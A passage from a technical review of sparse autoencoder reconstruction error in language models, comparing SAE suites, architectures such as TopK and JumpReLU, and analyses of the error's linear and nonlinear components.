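Two of the paper's results bear on model size, though neither is directly about SAE reconstruction error. One concerns how evenly the active latents share influence on the score of the correct next token. This evenness changed with the number of active latents but seemed not to depend on the size of the language model, so there is no sign here that SAEs for larger models waste more of their active latents.

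In Gemma 2 2B, transcoders, which predict an MLP layer's output from its input, added more loss than SAEs on the MLP output with the same L0. Earlier work on GPT-2 small had found the opposite. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that transcoders may not scale to larger or more modern models as well as SAEs. They also list other possible explanations, including differences in training and an error in one of the implementations.

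### One model, two very different figures

When He and colleagues replaced the residual stream at layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B with reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder with 131,072 latents, the model's loss rose by 0.162 nats.

Delisle and Tan's SAE for the middle of the same model added only 0.089 nats, with an eighth as many latents. Llama Scope's wider dictionary ought to do better. It has somewhat fewer active latents (about 50 instead of 64), but most of the gap probably comes from the difference in text. Delisle and Tan used short Wikipedia passages, while Llama Scope used passages of up to 1,024 tokens from a mixture that includes code and scientific papers, which is presumably harder to reconstruct.

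The two figures for Llama-3.1-8B differ by 0.073 nats, while the added loss for Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B differed by 0.009 in Delisle and Tan's results. A plot of figures from several suites against model size would therefore mostly show differences between evaluations.

The percentages are no safer. He and colleagues define explained variance as

$$\mathrm{EV} = 1 - \frac{\|x-\hat{x}\|^2}{\|x\|^2},$$

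without subtracting the average activation $\bar{x}$ in the denominator. Suppose that both squared lengths are averaged over tokens. The average of $\|x\|^2$ is then $V + \|\bar{x}\|^2$, where $V$ is the variance, so

$$\mathrm{EV} = 1 - \mathrm{FVU}\cdot\frac{V}{V+\|\bar{x}\|^2}.$$

Llama Scope's percentages are always at least as high as 1 minus FVU, and the difference depends on the subject model. If the squared length of the average activation equaled the variance, an SAE with an FVU of 0.2 would score 90% instead of 80%, and one that always output the average would score 50% instead of 0%. Lieberum and colleagues, McDougall and colleagues, and Qwen3-Instruct SAE all compare the error with that of predicting the mean, so Llama Scope's percentages aren't directly comparable with theirs.

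The training chapter of Qwen-Scope lists the settings of every SAE and reports that almost all of them have a negligible number of dead latents, but it gives no FVU or added loss. The later chapters cover applications such as steering and data filtering. The best figures for this suite so far are Delisle and Tan's own measurements on Qwen3-8B.

### Variation by layer and site

In those measurements, the choice of layer mattered a lot. With massive activations filtered out, Qwen3-8B's content FVU was 36% higher at layer 18 than at layer 7. By comparison, content FVU was 25% higher for Pythia-6.9B than for Pythia-1.4B, which is about a fifth of its size.

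*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* reports layer-by-layer results for SAEs on the residual stream and MLP output of Qwen3-1.7B. At both sites, the SAEs preserved most of the model's performance in the first two layers. Performance dropped markedly in layers 2 to 4, then gradually recovered in layers 5 to 27. The paper suggests that early layers hold simple local features, and that layers 2 to 4 are a transitional stage where features mix more. It doesn't test this explanation, but the pattern is less likely to be a quirk of one set of SAEs because it appears at both sites.

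The pattern can also make it misleading to compare averages between models in the suite. The 8B model's SAEs stop at layer 8, so their average would cover only early layers, including any difficult stretch like the one in the 1.7B model. The 1.7B model's average would cover all 28 layers, most of which come later.

Lieberum and colleagues describe the accuracy in Gemma 2 as changing smoothly from layer to layer, so the middle layer may be reasonably representative of the whole model. In Qwen3-1.7B, by contrast, moving two or three layers near the start changes the accuracy a lot.

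The hardest site also differs between suites. In both Gemma suites, SAEs on the residual stream add more loss than those on MLP or attention outputs, although FVU is roughly the same at all three. Lieberum and colleagues attribute this to all later layers depending on the residual stream, whereas a single layer's output is only a small part of it.

In Llama-3.1-8B, however, He and colleagues found that residual-stream SAEs generally did better than those at other sites on both added loss and explained variance. They guess that cross-layer superposition leaves only a fragment of a feature in each layer's output. In Qwen3-1.7B, SAEs on the attention output did worse than those on the residual stream or the MLP output. The ordering of sites therefore differs across all three model families. Some of this may be because the groups took activations at different points. For example, Google's SAEs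 read the attention output before its final linear step, while the Qwen3-Instruct SAEs read it afterwards.

Widening a dictionary can make reconstruction worse at some sites. At the attention output of layer 2 in Qwen3-1.7B, the 65K dictionary explained unusually little of the variance, whatever its L0. A wider dictionary can always match a narrower one by leaving its extra latents unused, so the poor result must come from training rather than from the activations.

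### Variation by token position and text

Accuracy also depends on a token's position in the passage. In the middle of Gemma 2 9B, Lieberum and colleagues found that the reconstruction error starts close to zero and climbs rapidly over the first few tokens. For the residual stream, the error keeps rising but gradually levels off. For attention outputs, it is nearly flat after about 100 tokens, and for MLP outputs, it peaks around the tenth token and then declines slightly. The other models, layers and widths gave similar curves.

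They suspect that attention does more when it has a lot of earlier text to draw on, while MLP layers mostly handle local tasks such as recognising short phrases. Whatever the reason, a residual-stream SAE will look more accurate on short passages than on long ones. The effect on added loss was harder to see because the measurements were noisy, but the first few tokens seemed slightly easier there too.

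He et al. tested the SAEs on much longer texts, using 166 documents cut to 8,192 tokens each. In the last 1,024 tokens, the mean squared error was 12% higher than on text like the SAEs' training data, even though the average number of active latents had risen from 50 to 55. The documents came from a different collection, so length may not account for the whole 12%. The increase is still larger than the change Delisle and Tan measured between Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B.

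The added loss also depends on the kind of text. Lieberum and colleagues tested their SAEs on parts of the Pile and found that they added the least loss on a set of formulaic mathematics problems and the most on Europarl, the multilingual proceedings of the European Parliament. They think this is because the SAEs' training text was mostly English. If so, the error on Europarl reflects the SAEs' training data rather than the complexity of Gemma's representations of French or Finnish.

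He and colleagues ran the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B on real conversations and replaced its activations with reconstructions from the SAE they had trained on the base model. This added 0.090 nats of loss, compared with 0.162 for the base model on ordinary text. They caution that the smaller increase shows only that predictions on this kind of text are less sensitive to the SAE's errors, not that the SAE suits the chat model better.

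Lieberum and colleagues found that replacing the activations of Gemma 2 9B's chat version with reconstructions from a base-model SAE sometimes lowered the loss on users' messages. Their explanation is that chat models are trained to write good replies, not to predict what users will type, so they don't predict users' messages especially well even with their original activations. On the model's own replies, the base-model SAEs added almost as little loss as SAEs trained on the chat model, but the two kinds of SAE differed more in FVU.

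In Qwen-Scope, Deng and colleagues trained the SAEs for the largest dense model, Qwen3.5-27B, on the chat version and those for the other six models on base versions. If the 27B model turned out to have an unusually low added loss, its chat training would be as good an explanation as its size.

### A comparison in which larger models looked easier

*Sparsification and Reconstruction from the Perspective of Representation Geometry* found lower error for larger models among Pythia-70M, GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B, but the Gemma SAE also had a much higher share of active latents than the Pythia one. The layers differed too. The Pythia and GPT-2 activations came from the last layer of each model, and the Gemma activations from layer 19 of 26. To study the geometry of concepts, the researchers wrote prompts packed with words from a few categories, such as months, weekdays and chemical elements,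 and then removed tokens they considered irrelevant, such as prepositions and conjunctions. This choice makes sense for their purpose, but it makes the average error a poor estimate of the error on ordinary text.

The order reverses when the number of active latents is held at 64. In Delisle and Tan's results, content FVU was almost twice as high for Gemma-2-2B as for Pythia-70M, so the smaller model's activations were easier to reconstruct. But the reconstruction errors affected Gemma's predictions less, adding about half as much loss as they did for Pythia.

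### Matched comparisons that the suites allow

The newer suites are much better for studying the effect of model size, because their developers used the same settings for several models. Qwen-Scope's SAEs for Qwen3.5-2B and Qwen3.5-9B cover every layer, have 16 latents per residual-stream dimension and come with $k = 50$ or $k = 100$. The residual stream has 2,048 dimensions in the 2B model and 4,096 in the 9B model. At $k = 50$, the 2B model's SAEs therefore have one active latent for every 41 dimensions, while the 9B model's have one for every 82. Using $k = 100$ for the 9B model also gives one for every 41.

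A researcher could therefore compare the models without training anything, first at the same number of active latents and then at the same number of active latents per dimension. If the 9B model had the higher error in the first comparison but not in the second, the fixed $k$ would explain the gap. The Pythia results make this check necessary, although it covers only a small range of model sizes.

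Gemma Scope 2 covers models that span a hundredfold range in size. McDougall and colleagues trained residual-stream SAEs at about 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the way through each model, with widths from 16K to 1M and target L0 values (average numbers of active latents) of 10, 50 and 150. The training penalty pulls L0 towards the target, so it should match more closely across models than in the first suite. The table compares the SAEs in the middle of each model, taking the width of the residual stream into account.

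| Model | Dimensions | Latents per dimension, 65K dictionary | Latents per dimension, 262K dictionary | Dimensions per active latent at L0 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 640 | 102 | 410 | 13 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 1,152 | 57 | 228 | 23 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2,560 | 26 | 102 | 51 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 3,840 | 17 | 68 | 77 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5,376 | 12 | 49 | 108 |

Comparing SAEs of the same width and L0 would be biased against large models, because the largest model would have about an eighth as many latents per dimension as the smallest, and an eighth as many active latents per dimension. But the table also includes two dictionaries with the same relative width. The 65K dictionary for the 270M model and the 262K dictionary for the 4B model both have 102 latents per dimension. With an L0 of 10 for the smaller model and 50 for the larger one, the active latents per dimension would also be roughly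 equal, at one for every 64 and 51 dimensions respectively.

The technical paper doesn't make these comparisons. According to its text, a plot shows the trade-off between sparsity and accuracy in the middle of each Gemma model, but the plot's caption mentions only the 1B model. The paper reports that wider dictionaries and higher L0 values reduce the error, which smaller studies had already shown.

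McDougall and colleagues finetuned some of the suite's SAEs to preserve the model's predictions, so a comparison should leave those out. Comparing total FVU would also be risky, because Delisle and Tan found that massive activations make total FVU about half the content FVU in the 1B model, and the distortion may differ in the other models.

The Gemma 2 models from the first suite also don't fit in this series, because their SAEs were trained differently. The newer SAEs were trained with a penalty on latents that activate too often, which removed all latents active on more than 10% of tokens. They also have a Matryoshka loss, which trains the first latents in the dictionary to give a usable reconstruction without the rest. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, this loss is meant to reduce feature absorption, in which a specific latent activates in place of a more general one on some inputs.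 Both changes are meant to improve the latents but may reduce reconstruction accuracy, so either could cause a higher error in Gemma 3 27B than in Gemma 2 27B.

Qwen-Scope's mixture-of-experts models allow comparisons between models of different sizes with the same residual stream width. In the Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 families, and among the four Pythia models that Delisle and Tan tested, every larger model has a wider residual stream, so it is hard to tell whether an SAE's reconstruction is worse because the vector is longer or because of what the model has learned. Qwen3-30B-A3B has about 18 times as many parameters as Qwen3-1.7B, but both have a residual stream of 2,048 dimensions. Deng and colleagues trained SAEs with 32K latents and $k = 50$ on the base versions of both.

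The comparison is imperfect. The 30B model has 48 layers and Qwen3-1.7B has 28, so their layers must be paired by relative depth. The 30B model also uses only about 3 billion of its parameters on each token, so it is closer to Qwen3-1.7B in computation than in size. Extreme activations were most common in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, so the filter that Deng and colleagues applied to their training data probably removed more from Qwen3-1.7B than from the 30B model. But if the SAEs for the 30B model had a clearly higher content FVU at most depths, vector length could not be the reason.

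## How far better training reduces the error on the same model

SAEs improved as researchers applied them to larger models. Anthropic's SAEs for the one-layer transformer and Claude 3 Sonnet used ReLU with a penalty on the size of the latents (the L1 penalty). OpenAI used TopK for GPT-4, and Google DeepMind used JumpReLU for Gemma 2. If the error stays level over time, better SAEs may have offset the greater difficulty of reconstructing larger models. Researchers have to test several designs on one model at the same L0 to separate the two effects.

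### Removing the L1 penalty

Shrinkage limits accuracy even when the dictionary is perfect. If an activation has a component of length $a$ along one latent's direction, and no other active latent overlaps with it, the L1 penalty lowers the latent's value from $a$ to $a - \lambda/2$. Each active latent then leaves a squared error of $\lambda^2/4$, which a wider dictionary doesn't remove. A heavier penalty reduces the number of active latents but increases the error each one leaves.

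Gated SAEs apply the penalty to the decision whether a latent is active, but not to the estimate of how strongly it is active. Both parts of the encoder use the same direction, with a separate scale and offset for each, so the design adds only two parameters per latent. The yes-or-no decision provides no gradient, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues penalise the values that are thresholded to make it, and also train those values to reconstruct the activation through a frozen copy of the decoder. A training step then takes up to 50% more compute, so they gave the ReLU SAEs in their comparison 50% more latents.

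"Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders" tested Gated SAEs on a one-layer model, Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B. At many sites in these models, the Gated SAE needed half as many active latents as the ReLU SAE to recover the same share of the loss.

Correcting shrinkage accounts for only a small part of this gain. In the one-layer model, Rajamanoharan and colleagues froze the directions of trained ReLU SAEs and learned a new scale and offset for each latent. This corrected the shrinkage but left most of the gap to Gated SAEs, which suggests that Gated SAEs also learn better directions. The researchers add that ReLU SAEs tend to have many weakly active latents, which raise L0 and contribute little to the reconstruction. Pruning those latents might close some of the gap with little compute.

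Gao and colleagues found much the same when they compared ReLU with TopK. They recomputed the best values for the latents that a trained ReLU SAE had activated, but this closed only part of the gap in error between the two. Among SAEs with 32,768 latents, TopK had a lower error than ReLU at the same L0 and about the same error as Gated. TopK's lead over ReLU also grew as the dictionaries got wider. If larger models need wider dictionaries, studies that used ReLU SAEs may exaggerate how much harder large models are to reconstruct.

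### Letting the number of active latents vary

TopK gives every token exactly $k$ active latents, which Gao and colleagues consider "likely suboptimal", since some tokens presumably need more than others. BatchTopK only requires an average of $k$ per token across a batch. With $k = 80$ and a batch of 2,048 tokens, it keeps the 163,840 largest latent values in the batch, so one token may get 40 latents and another 150. After training, it instead keeps the values above a fixed threshold, so the result for one token doesn't depend on the others.

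In a JumpReLU SAE, latent $i$ has the threshold $\theta_i$, and every active latent adds a price $\lambda$ to the loss. Moving a threshold slightly changes nothing for almost any single activation, so the ordinary gradient is zero. The average loss over many activations does change smoothly, though. Rajamanoharan and colleagues show that its derivative is

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial \theta_i} = \Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\,2\theta_i\, d_i \cdot (x - \hat{x}) \,\big|\, \pi_i = \theta_i\big] - \lambda\Big)\, p_i(\theta_i).$$

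$\pi_i$ is the latent's value before the threshold, $d_i$ is its direction and $p_i$ is the probability density of $\pi_i$. The expression in brackets compares the accuracy lost by switching off latents that barely pass the threshold with the penalty $\lambda$ avoided. Training estimates this expression from the activations whose $\pi_i$ falls in a narrow window around $\theta_i$.

In the simplest case, where a latent matches its component of the activation perfectly, switching it off adds $\theta_i^2$ to the squared error. The threshold then settles at $\sqrt{\lambda}$. Latents above the threshold keep their full value, whereas an L1 penalty would subtract $\lambda/2$ from each.

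Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared JumpReLU, TopK and Gated SAEs on the residual stream, MLP output and attention output at three layers of Gemma 2 9B, using 131,072 latents and 8 billion training tokens. At the same L0, JumpReLU raised the model's loss less than Gated did, and about as much as TopK or slightly less. They call it "a mild improvement" over existing methods, partly because it is more efficient to train. They report very similar results from preliminary experiments on Pythia models but do not give the data.

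BatchTopK reconstructs better than TopK, according to the survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues, but its results against JumpReLU on Gemma-2-2B were mixed when judged by added loss.

### The designs side by side

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) examines how much data an SAE needs, but its results also allow a comparison of four designs on the same layer of Gemma-2-2B at nearly equal L0. The table shows the share of the loss that the SAEs failed to recover with 16,384 latents and 500 million training tokens. Matryoshka BatchTopK adds a Matryoshka loss like the one in Gemma Scope 2.

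| Design | Unrecovered loss, L0 of 80–84 | Unrecovered loss, L0 of 159–167 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3.6% | 2.3% |
| BatchTopK | 1.3% | 0.8% |
| JumpReLU | 1.3% | 0.8% |
| Matryoshka BatchTopK | 1.5% | 1.0% |

All the SAEs share the same subject model and zero-ablation baseline, so the ratio of two SAEs' unrecovered shares equals the ratio of the losses they add. Replacing ReLU with BatchTopK or JumpReLU reduced the added loss by almost two thirds at both sparsity levels. A ReLU SAE of the same width would need between 271 and 564 active latents to match BatchTopK's score at an L0 of 80.

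The differences among the three newer designs are close to the smallest the data can show. The scores for Gemma-2-2B come in steps of about 0.16 percentage points, probably because the model ran in 16-bit arithmetic, and Matryoshka is one step behind the other two.

Other settings matter more than the choice among these three designs. Doubling the number of active latents reduced BatchTopK's added loss by nearly 40%, and quadrupling the width at an L0 of 80 reduced it by about a quarter.

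These comparisons are valid only between SAEs with matching L0. One ReLU SAE in the study, with 65,536 latents, recovered 99.7% of the loss, more than any of the BatchTopK SAEs. But it averaged 1,924 active latents per token, which makes accurate reconstruction almost trivial because the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B has only 2,304 dimensions.

### A hundred times as much data

Ghosh and colleagues trained each kind of SAE on 5, 25, 50 and 500 million tokens. They conclude that reconstruction often comes close to its final accuracy with far fewer than 500 million. For BatchTopK with 16,384 latents and $k = 80$, the loss recovered rose only from 97.9% with 5 million tokens to 98.7% with 500 million.

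But the gain from more training data looks larger when measured as added loss. The unrecovered share fell from 2.1% to 1.3%, a reduction of 38%. A dictionary four times as wide benefited more, with its unrecovered share falling by half, from 2.0% to 1.0%. Most of the gain came early. After 50 million tokens, the share had already fallen to 1.5% in the narrower dictionary and 1.3% in the wider one.

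It is unclear how much of this gain comes from the data alone. Ghosh and colleagues write that they kept the number of training steps fixed and used each activation once. With a constant batch size, every SAE would then have received the same amount of data. Since the amounts differed, the SAEs trained on less data may also have had fewer steps.

The study also compares selecting training activations at random with selecting ones that are far apart from each other. Random selection gave more accurate reconstructions, but L0 differed here too. With 5 million tokens and $k = 80$, the SAE trained on randomly selected activations had 80 active latents and recovered 97.9% of the loss, while the other had 51 and recovered 95.1%. The activations selected to be far apart had norms 29% larger on average, which presumably left BatchTopK with a threshold too high for ordinary text. Some of the apparent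 benefit of random selection therefore comes from having more active latents.

Individual latents took longer to settle than overall accuracy did. Ghosh and colleagues paired the latents of each SAE with those of the 500-million-token SAE. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched those of the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. For BatchTopK, 2% of latents were shared at 5 million tokens and 29% at 50 million. Two SAEs can therefore be within a percentage point of each other in loss recovered while sharing almost no latents. However, 100% would be the wrong target, because even two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points learn substantially different latents.

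### Better searches and different objectives

Some of the error comes from the encoder, which picks latents in a single step and can miss the best combination in the dictionary. A slower algorithm, such as orthogonal matching pursuit, can search for a better combination. It chooses the latent whose direction is most aligned with the activation, finds the best value for it, and then repeats the search on the part of the activation that remains. After each addition, it recalculates the values of all the chosen latents.

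In their paper on Gated SAEs, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried a faster relative of this algorithm on trained dictionaries. With this search in place of the encoders, the best Gated dictionary was only marginally more accurate than the best ReLU dictionary. The Gated encoder also came much closer to the search's accuracy than the ReLU encoder did. Gated SAEs therefore seem to owe much of their advantage to choosing latents well, and less to having a better dictionary.

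*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) also uses matching pursuit to reduce reconstruction error, but in SAEs that save storage by giving each latent's direction only a few nonzero entries. On Qwen2.5-3B, the most compressed version stored 293 times fewer decoder values than an ordinary SAE, but its loss recovered was 84% of the ordinary SAE's.

A better search may also find features that the language model cannot use. Bricken and colleagues chose a weak encoder because of this risk. Rajamanoharan and colleagues regard this as an open question and did not use the search in their main results.

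Training can also target the predictions directly. Gao and colleagues mention a 2024 proposal by Dan Braun and others to train SAEs on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the subject model's predictions with and without the SAE, in place of the squared error. For a small reconstruction error $e$, this divergence is approximately

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, e^{\top} F e,$$

where the matrix $F$ describes how sensitive the predictions are to changes in each direction. Squared error treats all directions alike, whereas this objective tolerates large errors in directions that hardly affect the output. It should therefore lower the added loss for a given L0, but FVU could rise at the same time. The same caution applies to the finetuned SAEs in Gemma Scope 2. Training this way also costs more, because every step has to run the rest of the subject model forwards and backwards.

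### Accurate reconstruction and useful latents

Researchers want latents that correspond to real concepts, and a lower error doesn't guarantee that an SAE has them. Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench partly for this reason, adding tests of individual latents to the usual measures of accuracy. Ghosh and colleagues ran these tests on all their SAEs. The table shows some of the results for SAEs trained on 500 million tokens, with an L0 between 80 and 84. Higher scores are better in every column.

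| Design | Loss recovered | Freedom from absorption | Automated interpretability | Spurious correlation removal | Single-latent probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 96.4% | 0.726 | 0.849 | 0.207 | 0.806 |
| BatchTopK | 98.7% | 0.907 | 0.821 | 0.354 | 0.765 |
| JumpReLU | 98.7% | 0.865 | 0.822 | 0.325 | 0.748 |
| Matryoshka BatchTopK | 98.5% | 0.993 | 0.849 | 0.459 | 0.806 |
| BatchTopK, 65,536 latents | 99.0% | 0.750 | 0.831 | 0.261 | 0.731 |

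The first of the four tests gives a lower score when specific latents replace general ones, which is called absorption. The second, automated interpretability, measures how well a language model's description of a latent predicts when it activates. The third involves switching off a few latents to remove a misleading association from a classifier. The fourth, probing, checks whether a single latent can identify a given concept.

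The ranking by accuracy doesn't carry over to the other columns. Matryoshka reconstructs slightly less accurately than BatchTopK but matches or beats it on all four tests. ReLU adds almost three times as much loss as BatchTopK but ties for the best score on two of the tests. The wider BatchTopK dictionary has the lowest error but does worse than the narrower one on absorption, spurious correlations and probing.

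Some of these differences may be noise. The narrower BatchTopK SAE had probing scores of 0.732, 0.787, 0.729 and 0.765 at the four data budgets, which is a wider range than the gap between BatchTopK and Matryoshka in the table. The same SAEs' scores for spurious correlation removal varied much less, from 0.352 to 0.366, so Matryoshka's 0.459 is stronger evidence of a real difference.

Human raters have not found a clear difference in interpretability between the designs either. In the JumpReLU study, five people rated 405 latents from 81 SAEs and found JumpReLU, TopK and Gated latents about equally interpretable. In the earlier comparison of Gated with ReLU, raters found Gated latents slightly more interpretable, but the difference could have been chance ($p = 0.06$).

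A few latents may also improve accuracy without helping people understand the model. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that JumpReLU and TopK SAEs have more latents that activate on over 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs do, and that such latents tend to be harder to interpret. These latents make up less than 0.06% of the dictionary, or fewer than 79 of 131,072. But 79 latents that each activate on more than 10% of tokens would account for about 8 or more of the latents active on an average token. Rajamanoharan and colleagues suggest that Gated SAEs may already be close to the best accuracy possible without these latents. If so, part of the improvement since Gated SAEs came from allowing latents that are harder to interpret.

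A similar warning comes from synthetic data, where researchers know the true features. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite an experiment with 128 features in which TopK recovered 98.4% of them with $k = 20$ but only 23.4% with $k = 50$. A larger $k$ would normally reduce the reconstruction error.

### Method, model size and the floor

Switching from ReLU to the newer designs changes the error about as much as any difference between model sizes in Delisle and Tan's experiments. BatchTopK reduced the added loss in Gemma-2-2B by a factor of 2.8. Across the four Pythia models, using the same TopK recipe, the highest added loss was 2.2 times the lowest. Comparing a small model's ReLU SAE with a large model's TopK SAE could therefore completely hide a real effect of size.

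The choice among the newer designs matters much less. At an L0 of 80, Matryoshka adds roughly an eighth more loss than BatchTopK, similar to the 10% difference between Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B in Delisle and Tan's results. That is enough to obscure the effect of model size in a family like Gemma 2, but too little to explain the rise in content FVU across the Pythia series, where the design was fixed.

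In principle, removing the L1 penalty lowers an SAE's irreducible error because it eliminates the $\lambda^2/4$ that the penalty adds for every active latent. OpenAI fitted its scaling laws to TopK SAEs, which have no such penalty, so their irreducible term already excludes this error. BatchTopK and JumpReLU might lower it further by using fewer latents on easy tokens and more on hard ones, while keeping the average number per token the same. No published fit appears to compare the irreducible errors of different designs on one model, and the small gains over TopK at ordinary widths don't suggest a large drop.

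More training data brings an SAE closer to the lowest error its design allows, but does not change that limit. A better search for active latents can reduce the error at every width, so it could also lower the floor, but only to the extent that the encoder's mistakes cause it.

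## What the unexplained part consists of

How far the error floor can be lowered depends on what the error consists of. Adding latents helps if the SAE is missing rare concepts, but does little about random noise in the activations. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) measures how much of the error can be predicted linearly from the original activation, and how that share changes as the dictionary gets wider.

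### Predicting the error from the activation

They studied 329 published SAEs from Gemma Scope (for Gemma 2 2B and 9B) and Llama Scope (for Llama 3.1 8B), using 300 passages of 1,024 tokens from the Pile. They dropped the first 200 tokens of each passage, because early tokens are easier to reconstruct, which left about 247,000 activations. They fitted each regression on 150,000 of these and tested it on the rest.

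One regression predicts only the size of the error. It looks for a vector $a$ such that

$$a \cdot x \approx \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 .$$

Engels and colleagues report that predictions from the activation explained between 70% and 95% of the variance in error size. These predictions were less accurate in the first and last few layers. In Gemma 2 9B, simpler predictors, such as the length of the activation or the model's loss on the token, did much worse. The identity of the token was a better predictor than the activation in the first few layers, but not in later ones.

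A linear formula can predict a vector's squared length exactly if the vector is a sum of perpendicular unit directions $y_i$, each either absent or present with a fixed strength $s_i$. The squared length is then the sum of $s_i^2$ over the directions present, which equals the vector's dot product with $a = \sum_i s_i y_i$. So if the error consists largely of directions the SAE hasn't learned, a linear formula should predict its size well.

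The other regression predicts the whole error vector, using a matrix $B$ with $d^2$ weights:

$$x - \hat{x} = Bx + \text{remainder}.$$

Here $Bx$ is the linear error and the remainder is the nonlinear error. The linear error accounted for 15% to 72% of the variance of the error vector, with lower values for wider dictionaries and for SAEs with more active latents. Shrinkage explains only some of the linear error. If the SAEs' reconstructions were simply too small, $Bx$ would point in the same direction as $x$ and their cosine similarity would be near 1, but it was about 0.5.

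To see how the two parts change with width, Engels and colleagues express the nonlinear error as a share of the activation's variance. This share is roughly

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}} \approx \mathrm{FVU}\,(1 - R^2),$$

where $R^2$ is the linear share of the error. For example, an SAE with an FVU of 0.30 and an $R^2$ of 0.50 has a nonlinear FVU of 0.15. A wider one with an FVU of 0.20 and an $R^2$ of 0.25 has the same nonlinear FVU.

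The numbers above are invented, but researchers found this pattern at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. At a fixed L0, widening the dictionary reduced the linear error but left the nonlinear error roughly constant. Allowing more active latents (a higher L0) reduced the nonlinear error.

Larger SAEs also had high error on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones. Engels and colleagues could accurately predict a larger SAE's squared error on each token by multiplying a small SAE's error on that token by a single constant, although the predictions were worse when the SAEs differed more in width. In a sample of 100 tokens, each token's linear error shrank as width increased, while its nonlinear error mostly stayed the same.

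### Whether the two parts differ in kind

A regression will split any error into two parts, even if both have the same cause. Engels and colleagues therefore chose an SAE whose linear and nonlinear errors were about equal in size and trained a new SAE on each error. The SAE trained on the linear error had an FVU of about 0.54, compared with 0.59 for the nonlinear error, and its latents scored about five percentage points higher on automated interpretability.

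These differences are modest. The new SAE still explained about 41% of the variance of the nonlinear error, which suggests that this error has some structure. The nonlinear error also harms the model's predictions. Adding one part of the error back to the reconstruction improved predictions roughly in proportion to the size of that part, whichever part it was.

### Why the constant is an assumption

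Engels and colleagues hypothesize that nonlinear error stays constant as dictionaries grow beyond the sizes they tested. Gemma Scope's dictionaries range from about 16,000 to 1 million latents, a factor of 64. Over that range, an error that fell as slowly as the one Gao and colleagues measured on random noise would drop by only 15%.

The nonlinear error stayed flat as the dictionary widened at two middle layers. Engels and colleagues also tested an earlier and a later layer of each Gemma model (5 and 19 in the 2B model, 9 and 31 in the 9B model), where the error fell somewhat. This result is less certain because there are fewer SAEs at those layers.

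The regression can also misclassify unlearned concepts as nonlinear error. Engels and colleagues tested the method on synthetic activations, each a sum of about 100 directions from 100,000 random ones in 4,000 dimensions. To imitate an imperfect SAE, they left some directions out of the reconstruction. They added no noise, so the error consisted entirely of missing directions. A linear formula should ideally have recovered all of it, but part of the variance went unexplained, most of all when an intermediate number of directions was missing.

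A short calculation gives the same shape. Suppose that the missing directions carry a share $s$ of the variance and overlap evenly with the learned ones, so that no subspace separates the two. The best linear guess at the missing part is then $s\,x$, and the variance left over is

$$s(1-s)^2 + (1-s)s^2 = s(1-s).$$

If 20% of the variance is missing, 16% would count as nonlinear error, even though all of it comes from linear features that the SAE could learn. This effect can't explain the flat line, because the nonlinear error would shrink with $s$, falling to 9% when 10% of the variance is missing. But it might explain the decline in the other layers.

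The method did work on more realistic synthetic data, which Engels and colleagues built from the latents of a trained SAE. The estimated nonlinear error correlated at 0.90 with the amount of noise they added to the reconstruction.

### Five possible causes

Engels and colleagues describe the error as a sum of three terms:

$$x - \hat{x} = \text{unlearned features} + \text{dense part} + \text{introduced error}.$$

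The dense part is whatever in the activation can't be written as a sparse sum of directions. The introduced error is what the SAE gets wrong about features it has learned, for example by giving a latent the wrong value. "Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders" tentatively attributes the linear error mostly to the dense part and to features the SAE hasn't learned, and the nonlinear error mostly to the introduced error.

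Researchers have proposed more specific causes as well. The table gives what each would predict if it acted alone.

| Cause | Wider dictionary, same $k$ | Larger subject model, same width and $k$ | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare concepts not yet learned | Error keeps falling | Higher error if the model knows more concepts | None |
| Dense or noisy components | Error barely falls | Higher error if noise fills a longer vector | In practice, yes |
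| Curved or multidimensional structures | Error falls, perhaps slowly | Higher error if the structures are more numerous or complex | None from curvature alone |
| Weak encoder | Error levels off | Unclear | Until the encoder improves |
| More than $k$ concepts active at once | Error levels off | Higher error if more concepts occur together | Until $k$ rises |

With the same encoder and $k$, the error could keep falling indefinitely as training compute grew only if it came from rare concepts and curved structures. Removing error caused by a weak encoder or a small $k$ would require a stronger encoder or a larger $k$, not just a larger SAE. True noise would leave some error in any sparse description short enough to be useful.

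### A long tail of rare concepts

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, work out how an SAE should divide its latents among features. They assume that each latent serves one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular subspaces. If feature $i$ occurs on a fraction $p_i$ of tokens and gets $n_i$ latents, the expected loss is

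$$\sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i),$$

where $L_i(n_i)$ is the loss on that feature when it occurs. In the simplest case, one latent reconstructs a feature perfectly, so the best use of $N$ latents is to cover the $N$ most frequent features. If frequency falls with rank as $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ and $\alpha$ is positive, the features left out contribute

$$\sum_{i>N} p_i \propto N^{-\alpha}.$$

The error falls as a power law in the number of latents, with no floor. There are only rough guesses for its exponent, $\alpha$. One guess assumes that $\alpha$ equals the exponent with which a language model's loss falls as its parameters increase, which earlier studies put at 0.07 and 0.34. Halving the error would take about 20,000 times as many latents at the lower value and 8 times as many at the higher one.

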